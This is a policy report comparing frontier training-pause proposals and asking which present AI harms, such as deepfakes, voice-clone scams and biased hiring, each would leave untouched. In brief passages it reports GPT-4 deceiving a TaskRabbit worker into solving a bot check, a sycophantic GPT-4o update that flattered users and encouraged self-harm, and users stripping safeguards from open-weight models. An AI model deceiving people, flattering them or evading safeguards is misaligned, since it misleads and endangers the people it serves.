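# Which present AI harms would continue under a frontier training pause

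## What a frontier training pause would stop and what it would allow

A frontier training pause is a voluntary or legally required halt to training new AI models above a stated size or capability. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause such training for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No pause followed, but researchers and campaigners have since drafted longer and stricter versions, mostly because they fear that a future system could escape human control.

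Present AI harms, as distinct from those forecast for later systems, include sexual images of classmates, scams that clone a relative's voice, hiring tools that disadvantage some groups, and generated pictures that compete with the artists whose work the models were trained on. A pause would restrict the training of new models, but most present harms come from the use of existing ones. How much of the harm a pause would reach therefore depends on which computations it covers, and the proposals differ on that by as much as a thousandfold.

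### Training, use and the size of a run

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question or caption, into an output, such as an answer or picture. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. Developers usually start with pretraining, a large stage that fits the weights to general patterns in an enormous collection of text, images or sound. Post-training covers the smaller, later stages that shape the finished model's behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. A hobbyist who adjusts a finished image generator's weights on twenty photographs of one person, so that it draws that person well, is also doing post-training.

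Inference means running a trained model to get answers, images or actions from it. It doesn't change the model's weights, and generating one image costs almost nothing compared with training. A pause on training, taken literally, would not restrict any inference.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, and they cannot recall the copies. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the hosted model, which they can change or withdraw.

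Most proposals measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total is an imperfect proxy for how capable the resulting model will be. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit capability itself, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A compute threshold is the number of training FLOP above which a proposal forbids or supervises a run.

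Training compute figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24. According to Scher and colleagues, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would need two years of running nonstop at full speed to reach 10^24.

### What the main proposals forbid

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It did not set a compute threshold in FLOP. It called for researchers to spend the pause making existing powerful systems more accurate and robust, so those systems would have stayed in service.

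The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty under which nobody could train a general AI system with more than 10^12 parameters (roughly, weights), more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's, without a guarantee of safety. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. An international agency would also have to approve new training runs above some smaller size, perhaps a billion parameters, and would approve deployments after testing for dangerous capabilities. If its power over deployments covered models already on sale, it could restrict inference as well as training.

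PauseAI also proposes banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable when people use their systems to commit crimes. Both are separate instruments, meaning laws, contracts or industry rules that act on a harm whether or not training stops.

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code, data and estimated FLOP in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would not need permission.

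Scher and colleagues would also cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP, including any new training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues think large modifications to those models can be prevented, but they see no feasible way to stop people using them, so current uses of AI would continue.

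AI 2040: Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, starts with a broader stop and later relaxes it. The plan, whose six writers include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, according to Axios' *First look*. At first, all new training runs would stop, whatever their size, while inspectors checked that data centres were running only inference. Training would resume after the two governments had negotiated joint rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that from the early 2030s companies would train in monitored data centres under a capability ceiling that both governments raise in step, then stop again in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable humans. Businesses could use the models in the meantime. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo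 distinguished serving customers, which he wants kept private, from AI research, which he wants open to outside view.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite stop to the biggest training runs, according to Constantin's (2026) report from a New York Times conference, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Under his proposal, labs could still sell inference and would use the time to make models more reliable, close jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and help patch critical infrastructure. He would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

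| Proposal | What would stop | What would need approval | What would go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | No licence; independent audits recommended | Use of existing systems, smaller runs |
| PauseAI | General systems above 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or GPT-4's capability, until provably safe | Smaller runs above a set size; deployments | Narrow systems |
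| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 | Current uses, runs below 10^22, authorised exceptions |
| AI 2040: Plan A | At first, all new training | Later training, under a shared ceiling | Inference |
| Hendrycks | The biggest runs, indefinitely | Not part of his outline | Sale of inference; narrow models, including voice |

Hendrycks exempts voice models, presumably because they are unlikely to take over anything, but they are also used in cloned-voice scams. Under his version, a company could train a better voice model during the pause. Scher and colleagues leave a similar opening, since their technical body could authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. Image generators appear on neither list of examples, and whoever drafted the final text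 would decide whether they count as narrow.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. The MIRI draft sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set theirs at 10^25, and both Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre set theirs at 10^27. The thresholds for requiring a licence or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore be banned under the first two proposals and need only a licence under the other two.

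Any compute threshold would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^25 now. They would restrict AI research for that reason. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that each reduction would cover smaller and harder-to-find facilities.

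### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In late November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what its developers intend. The delay affects only the pretraining of one model at one company, so it is not a pause of the whole field. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

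Amodei wants a law requiring developers who train a model that advances the frontier to wait before using it in research on more capable successors. Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For the law, he proposes 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters story that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. Strictly speaking, the rule limits inference and not training, because it restricts one use of a finished model, and it would not affect someone using Claude to write a scam email.

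### An early image generator against the thresholds

Several present harms involve pictures, so an early open image generator makes a good test of what the thresholds catch. Stable Diffusion's developers released its weights in August 2022. The usual figure for training the first version is 150,000 hours on A100 chips, the Nvidia generation before the H100. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, which gives:

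150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

That figure is an upper limit, because chips are idle for much of any training run while they wait for data or for other chips. If they averaged 30 per cent of peak speed, a common assumption, the run used about 5 × 10^22 operations.

As a rough check, the yardstick from Scher and colleagues equates sixteen H100s running for a week, or 2,688 H100-hours, with 10^22 FLOP. An A100 has a little under a third of the speed of an H100, so 150,000 A100-hours amount to about 47,000 H100-hours. The ceiling then comes to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the direct result. This confirms only the multiplication, not the reported hours or the 30 per cent figure. But even at full speed, the true hours would have to be almost six times the reported ones for the run to reach the lowest ban threshold.

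| Line | FLOP | Stable Diffusion's run, at 5 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision, Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 5 to 17 times over |
| Post-training cap, Scher and colleagues (not for a run from scratch) | 10^23 | Between half the cap and 1.7 times it |
| Ban, Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 6 to 20 times under |
| Ban, PauseAI and Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 60 to 200 times under |
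| Ban, Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre | 10^27 | 6,000 to 20,000 times under |

A developer could thus train a model like Stable Diffusion from scratch without crossing any of the numerical bans. The 2023 letter would also allow it, since the letter drew the line at systems more powerful than GPT-4. It would be a model below the threshold, meaning a new model small enough that a given pause would still allow its training. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to approve the run. PauseAI's proposed agency might also have to approve it, because the model has roughly a billion parameters, about the size at which the group suggests approvals could begin.

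The job needs little hardware. A hundred H100s, working at the same share of their peak speed, would finish it in about twenty days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of that size fits inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would need about four months.

Newer methods need less compute. If the threefold yearly gain held for image models, two years of it would bring the compute needed to match Stable Diffusion under 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which any run must be reported. Stable Diffusion was released more than four years ago. The trend comes from language models, so this is a rough guide. Altering an existing model takes even less compute. One H100 running at full speed for a day performs fewer than 10^20 operations, less than a hundredth of the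 lowest threshold in any of the four treaties.

Plan A's opening phase is the exception on paper, since it stops every new run. But under the plan, 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips are expected to be located, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the same share applied to the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, about 300,000 would remain unlocated, which is plenty for image generators, though very few for a secret superintelligence project.

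### Four possible outcomes for a harm

The test for any present harm is whether it would continue unchanged, grow more slowly, shrink, or get worse if no training run above the threshold began after a given date. This test assumes that the pause holds everywhere, which is a favorable assumption for a pause.

A harm continues unchanged under a pause if it would follow about the same course without one. It can therefore be rising steeply, or falling because of a new law, and still count as unchanged. A harm grows more slowly if the pause holds it below the level it would otherwise have reached but above its level when the pause began, and it shrinks if the pause takes it below that starting level. It gets worse if the pause leaves it higher than it would otherwise have been.

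A hypothetical example shows why a harm's level and its growth need separate treatment. Suppose a kind of fraud costs victims $100 million a year and is growing by 40 per cent annually, with 30 points of that growth coming from more criminals using existing tools and 10 from better tools that only new frontier runs make possible. A pause would reduce losses from $140 million to $130 million in the first year and from $196 million to $169 million in the second, but losses would keep rising.

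A technology's effects can grow greatly through adoption alone. Kokotajlo argues in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over twenty years. He is talking about AI's effects in general, but harms that depend on cheap access and wide use would presumably grow too.

A pause could make a harm worse in at least two ways. Chips no longer used to train new models would probably go to inference, which could make existing tools cheaper to run; one interim measure on Kokotajlo's list would have companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers. A pause could also delay the correction of a fault in a model, if the fix needed a new pretraining run or more post-training than the cap allows. A pause would generally reduce only harms that come from the large runs themselves, such as the electricity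 they draw, or that depend on a steady supply of new frontier models.

Which harms would continue can also depend on the threshold. The MIRI ban at 10^24 FLOP is the lowest in the comparison, so a harm that would continue unchanged under it would also continue unchanged under bans at 10^25 or 10^27. But if a harm depended on new models from training runs between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, the choice of treaty would determine whether the pause affected it.

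## Four views on whether a pause helps with present harms

Within days of the 2023 letter, people began arguing over whether a pause would help those whom AI already harms. The Future of Life Institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, to support the letter's opening claim about profound risks. "Stochastic parrot" is their term for a program that strings words together from statistical patterns without understanding the text. On 31 March 2023 the four published a reply rejecting the letter's account of what is wrong with AI. Since then people have taken roughly four positions on the question, and a few have taken more than one.

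### Hold deployers responsible

According to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". DAIR is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. If the four are right, regulators should focus on the employer, police force or company using a system, rather than the size of the next training run. The four wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they also agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" about future digital minds overshadowed those recommendations.

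Bender applied the same reasoning to particular systems in testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. Officials and companies use automated systems to help decide who gets bail, which loans to approve, which job applications to read closely and how to allocate social benefits. For any such system, Bender would ask who is accountable for how it works and which existing regulations cover the activity. An employer's duty not to discriminate, for instance, applies whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* cites wrongful arrests among its examples. Those usually start with facial recognition, which police forces were using before ChatGPT.

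Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that pausing new development "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models". The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting the artists, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. A six-month pause on developing a successor to GPT-4 would not have addressed any of these harms. Kapoor and Narayanan suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and they worried that a pause would distract from harder debates like this.

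Since then the argument has turned more towards the companies' motives. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call talk of existential risk a scam. Phillips (2026) criticises the book from the left in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* and traces the idea to the scholar Lee Vinsel, who in 2021 coined "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the firms selling it.

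In October 2026, days after technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, Gebru said in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies were lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". Gebru called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) is less concerned with whether the hype is accurate than with how it helps the industry gather power and spread AI into more sectors. Green proposes organised opposition as the remedy.

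Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wants more than enforcement of existing laws. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion over claims that it had designed products it knew were addictive and harmful to children. Kak argued in Democracy Now!'s *Now Is the Time to Regulate AI Before It's Too Late* (2026) that fines come after the damage and that regulators need rules aimed at the business model.

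AI models can also cause harm before they are deployed. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models behind the summer's cyberattacks on government websites and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were still in testing, and no customer had used them. A training pause would not have stopped those tests, because they were inference rather than training, though it would mean no new models to test. MacCarthy and Beier want legally backed safety protocols for AI research.

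The attacks also weaken the description of AI as elaborate autocomplete, which Bender and Hanna rely on. But the point about deployers doesn't depend on that description, because a hiring filter can discriminate against women whether or not some other system can break into a server.

### Ease the race and give the law time

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) lists discrimination, misinformation, effects on labour and environmental degradation among the harms that AI systems "of any capacity" create. The institute's proposed pause would have left existing systems in use, so the argument that it would help with these harms has to be indirect, based on easing competition and gaining time.

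The institute suggested that AI companies might like to pause, but that each feels pressure to keep training and deploying larger models while its rivals do. If they all stopped publicly and together, none would lose ground, and their engineers could work on the systems people already use. PauseAI similarly argues in its *FAQ* that ordinary market dynamics lead companies to sacrifice safety for competitive advantage, so governments have to step in.

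*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter, called for a pause along with new regulators, outside audits, watermarking and liability for harm that AI causes. It argued that a long period with existing systems would "give society a chance to adapt". Legislatures often need years to pass a law, while companies now release new models every few months. During a pause, a law drafted this year would presumably still fit the technology when it took effect.

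The institute conceded that this work would take longer than six months, but it hoped the proposal would channel political will. There was little early evidence that it did. In the week of the letter, an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, urged governments to adopt a global ethical framework. Neither request needed an actual pause. According to Phillips, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

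PauseAI ties its demand to present harms more directly. Its 2026 campaign text, *AI is not just coming for your job*, argues that the race to automate work is also handing AI the decisions on hiring, firing, loans, diagnoses and bail, with nobody accountable when a decision is wrong. The group is recruiting unions, healthcare workers and creative industries on that basis, but it still demands a pause on the most dangerous systems.

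Scher and colleagues make the narrower claim that a halt would also be an effective tool against geopolitical destabilisation, mass unemployment and misuse of powerful AIs, and that people who don't worry about AI takeover might support it for those reasons. But they are writing about risks from future systems as these become more capable tools, so their claim doesn't cover a translator who lost clients to a model released in 2024.

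Some people in the AI safety debate object to using current harms to argue for a frontier pause. They argue that harm from existing AI systems is not a reason for governments to stop the training of bigger ones, because a pause would leave the existing systems alone.

Some of the institute's own examples are open to this objection. Its FAQ mentions a drug-design model that researchers showed in 2022 could generate new biochemical weapons, GPT-4 tricking a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test that keeps bots out, and a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have permitted all three models.

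The same critics complain that campaigners switch between "existing models cause this harm" and "a future model could cause it". The difference matters especially in arguments over open-weight models, because the two claims support different rules. Keeping the next model's weights private comes too late to prevent a harm if anyone can already download a model that causes it, and past cases aren't evidence of a harm that only a future model could cause.

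One reply is that strictly enforcing laws against present harms, such as training on authors' work without permission or on images of child abuse, would make frontier models much harder to build, so people who want a pause have good reason to care about those harms. This may well be right, but it is an argument for enforcing those laws, and any resulting reduction in harm would come from the enforcement rather than the pause.

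The one claim the objection doesn't refute is that a pause could stop a present harm from growing if more capable models would have caused the growth.

### Do both, with different tools

The Future of Life Institute has mostly treated present and future harms as separate problems. Its FAQ calls them "not mutually exclusive challenges", and its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In October 2023 the institute and the youth group Encode Justice asked for three US policies that would address both. *Our Position on AI* (2024) supports a pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years. It also describes a separate campaign to ban deepfakes, which suggests that the institute does not expect the pause to deal with them.

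In 2023 a working group on AI policy at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton also held that present-day harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention". VentureBeat reported that Alondra Nelson, a professor there who had served in the Biden administration, quoted the group after sharing a separate statement on AI harms that Gebru had signed. Even the reply to the pause letter is compatible with the group's position. It objected to the letter's priorities and its picture of AI, but someone who shares both objections can still want attention paid to future risks.

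Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, took the same position in September 2026, when the heads of the large AI companies called for a slowdown. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Greer calls for strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. A frontier pause could entrench those companies, because the current leaders would keep selling their best models and no newcomer could legally train a better one.

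An essay in TIME proposes tools that would serve both purposes. Governments would monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what, the public would have more say over computing power and data, and independent auditors would examine AI companies' work. Audits are the most convincing of these for present harms, since auditors have already found bias in facial recognition. Monitoring computing power looks much weaker, since adapting an image generator uses too little to be detected.

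Phillips adds a reason for sceptics on the left to take future risks seriously. Many of the people raising the alarm do not profit from AI hype, including independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to banking systems. Phillips compares the situation to the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which a wolf does eventually come.

Hardly anyone disputes that reducing present AI harms and preventing future ones both matter. It's less clear how to choose between them when a legislature has time for only one AI bill, or when a campaign group can afford only one lobbyist.

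### Adapt, with or without limits on training

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to a harm into five stages. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event has wider effects. A training pause acts on the first stage, while adaptation takes the first two as given and works on the last three.

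Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write targeted phishing emails to gain access to an arms manufacturer's files. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details private. It can stop the attempt from succeeding by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a theft by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. These measures work regardless of the model's age or size.

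Bernardi and colleagues recommend more of this work because controls on models become harder to maintain. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Users who have a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and weights can leak. Llama's appeared online a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers on request. Bernardi and colleagues say open-weight models have already caused harms including sexual deepfakes and generated images of child abuse.

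However, they describe adaptation as a complement to controls on AI capabilities, much as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions. Citing them in support of adapting instead of pausing overstates their position.

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that containment might suit nuclear weapons, but that language models are far cheaper to build and the know-how is widespread. A compressed model in the same class as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection rules that would differ between, for example, a search engine and a medical assistant.

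In November 2026 they returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the lag, the effects of existing models, including harmful ones, would keep arriving for years after a pause began.

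Other opponents think a pause would itself do damage. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause in some countries would move the work to others, that alignment research would stall without new models to study, and that a global ban strong enough to work would risk permanent tyranny. Only the point about research bears much on present harms. Belrose argues that experiments on real large models led to the training methods that made them helpful, mostly harmless assistants. But researchers could still study today's models during a pause, and some of the worst present harms come from people who avoid or remove such training.

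PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* answers some of these worries. The group would state the conditions for resuming development in advance and avoid centralising AI development in a single organisation. It agrees that a pause by one country would probably fail, so it proposes a treaty.

Amodei opposes a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and Amodei believes developers can build it safely. Amodei also expects these systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is the argument most relevant to present harms, because it implies that a pause would hold back defenders as well as attackers. Amodei runs a company that sells such systems, and Amodei's examples are mostly large threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It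 isn't obvious that a bank needs a better frontier model to stop a cloned-voice scam when it could delay large transfers by a day.

### The questions that divide them

A pause's effect on a present harm depends largely on whether the models people can already download are good enough to cause it. Bernardi and colleagues show that by 2024 they were good enough to make sexual deepfakes. Even a pause that everyone obeyed could not take those models away. The answer may be different for harms that depend on a hosted model, which its company can withdraw with or without a pause.

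The camps also disagree about what makes harms grow. Scher and colleagues expect mass unemployment and misuse to worsen as models become more capable, so they expect a halt to help. Bernardi and colleagues emphasise falling costs and wider access, both of which could continue under a pause. If capability is the cause, a harm should jump after a better model comes out and then level off, whereas if price and access are the cause, it should keep growing between releases as more people start using existing tools. Both causes can also operate at once.

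A pause could also leave people with faulty models for longer, since a newer model may make fewer factual errors, resist manipulation better or treat applicants more evenly. Pause supporters answer that developers can improve existing models without a new frontier run, as the 2023 letter asked them to do. Both sides assume that whoever runs the model wants it fixed. A fraudster does not, and a company that bought a biased screening tool may have no reason to replace it unless a court or regulator gives it one.

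Finally, they disagree about how a pause would affect other legislation. The Future of Life Institute expects it to give lawmakers time and political will, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to be a distraction, a prediction that evidence could test. Gebru suspects that companies might accept new rules about hypothetical systems to escape existing laws on the systems they sell. A bill that combined a pause with liability for present harms would partly meet her objection, but one that granted companies immunity in return for pausing would confirm her suspicion.

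## Models already released: which can be withdrawn or repaired

The 2023 open letter asked AI companies to use a pause to make their existing systems more accurate and robust. A company can repair a hosted model for all its users at once, but if it has published the model's weights, it cannot repair the copies others have downloaded.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight release

A developer usually releases an open-weight model by uploading it to a site such as Hugging Face. Users download the files and run them on their own or rented machines, without further contact with the developer. If the developer deletes the original, existing copies still work, and anyone who has one can upload it again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in August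 2025, more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. A company that hosts its model can notice one account sending thousands of similar requests and close it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once the weights are public, developers cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Some of these researchers work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

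If the developer learns of a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but that helps only the people who install it. A business that has adapted the old version would have to adapt and test the new one, and may never hear of the correction. Flaws in a popular base model, including bias, can therefore persist in products that other companies built on it. A fraudster has good reason to keep the old version, and users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards.

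Casper and colleagues add that different people in different countries often modify an open-weight model several times before anyone is hurt. That makes it hard to say who should be held responsible for the harm. One company usually runs a hosted model, and a court can order that company to pay or to change the product.

Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can publish the weights of a hosted model later but cannot make an open model private again. A training pause would not forbid companies to publish models they have already trained, so without a separate rule against it, the number of downloadable models could keep growing after the last large run ended.

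Scher and colleagues considered it infeasible to stop people using these copies, so their draft treaty limits only how much anyone may change them. The largest post-training run allowed under its cap would take about ten weeks on sixteen H100s. Most changes hobbyists make are far smaller and would need no permission.

### Takedowns that left copies in use

In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech generator that can produce conversations of up to 90 minutes and four voices. By 4 September, less than two weeks after the release, Microsoft had taken down the original repository and models, but volunteers had already made a backup. On 5 September Microsoft announced on its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose and had removed the text-to-speech code. On 6 September the volunteers announced on their own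 page, also titled *VibeVoice* (2025), that unofficial code for further training would follow soon.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after a similar removal. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, journalists describe asking Hugging Face why it still hosted the model and finding soon afterwards that it had disappeared. Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, the company that had published it. The model was still available on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of variants. Someone has since put a copy back on Hugging Face, titled *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and described as an archive of the page that Runway took down.

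Variants that site owners remove for cause also reappear. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes users re-uploading models that Civitai had deleted.

Withdrawing a model can still make it much less accessible, as Casper and colleagues accept, and a casual user who meets an error page may well give up. The largest open-weight models also need more hardware and expertise than most people have, so many users reach them through companies that run them for a fee. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for outside developers had handled at the end of March.

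A hosting company like Fireworks can filter requests or stop offering a model, and a law could require it to do so whether or not training continues. Neither measure would affect people who run models at home. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. Small models would catch up more slowly under a pause that stopped people from training new ones, but the proposed pauses mostly exempt small training runs.

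### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

By recent estimates, open-weight models are two months to a year behind hosted ones. Their permanence would matter less if the gap were many years, because companies could still control most of what AI can do.

The newest figures are from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap for Kimi was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. Raschka notes that the labs may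 have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other tests show longer gaps. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in an October 2025 estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured hacking and related skills, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model.

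*How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 tests and finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The analysis suggests that makers of open-weight models may partly train for the public tests, in which case the gap on real work may be wider still. It also gives reasons the figures could be too high. For example, outside companies often run the open-weight models during private tests, and sometimes run them badly.

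The *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than a hundred contributors, puts open-weight models three to twelve months behind the frontier. The estimates probably differ mainly because they use different tests, and none suggests a lag of several years.

The lag between open-weight models and the frontier is a rough measure of how much more capability could still reach the public during a pause. If the frontier stood still, makers of open-weight models would catch up as long as the treaty's threshold let them keep training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's proposed limit and below PauseAI's. Under PauseAI's limit, Moonshot could train and publish more models of that size throughout the pause, unless they exceeded the proposal's other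 limits.

For many present harms, though, how far a model is behind the frontier matters less than whether it is good enough for the task. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. GLM 5.3 was more than half a year behind the best hosted models at such work.

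### Vulnerable chatbot users and the end of GPT-4o

When the company behind a hosted model learns of harm, it can update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI used versions of nearly all of these measures on GPT-4o, which was for a long time the main model in ChatGPT.

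In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. People outside the company found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, as Casper and colleagues recount. Within days, OpenAI restored the previous version for all ChatGPT users. If OpenAI had published the April version's weights, as it did for gpt-oss-120b four months later, the faulty model would still be in circulation.

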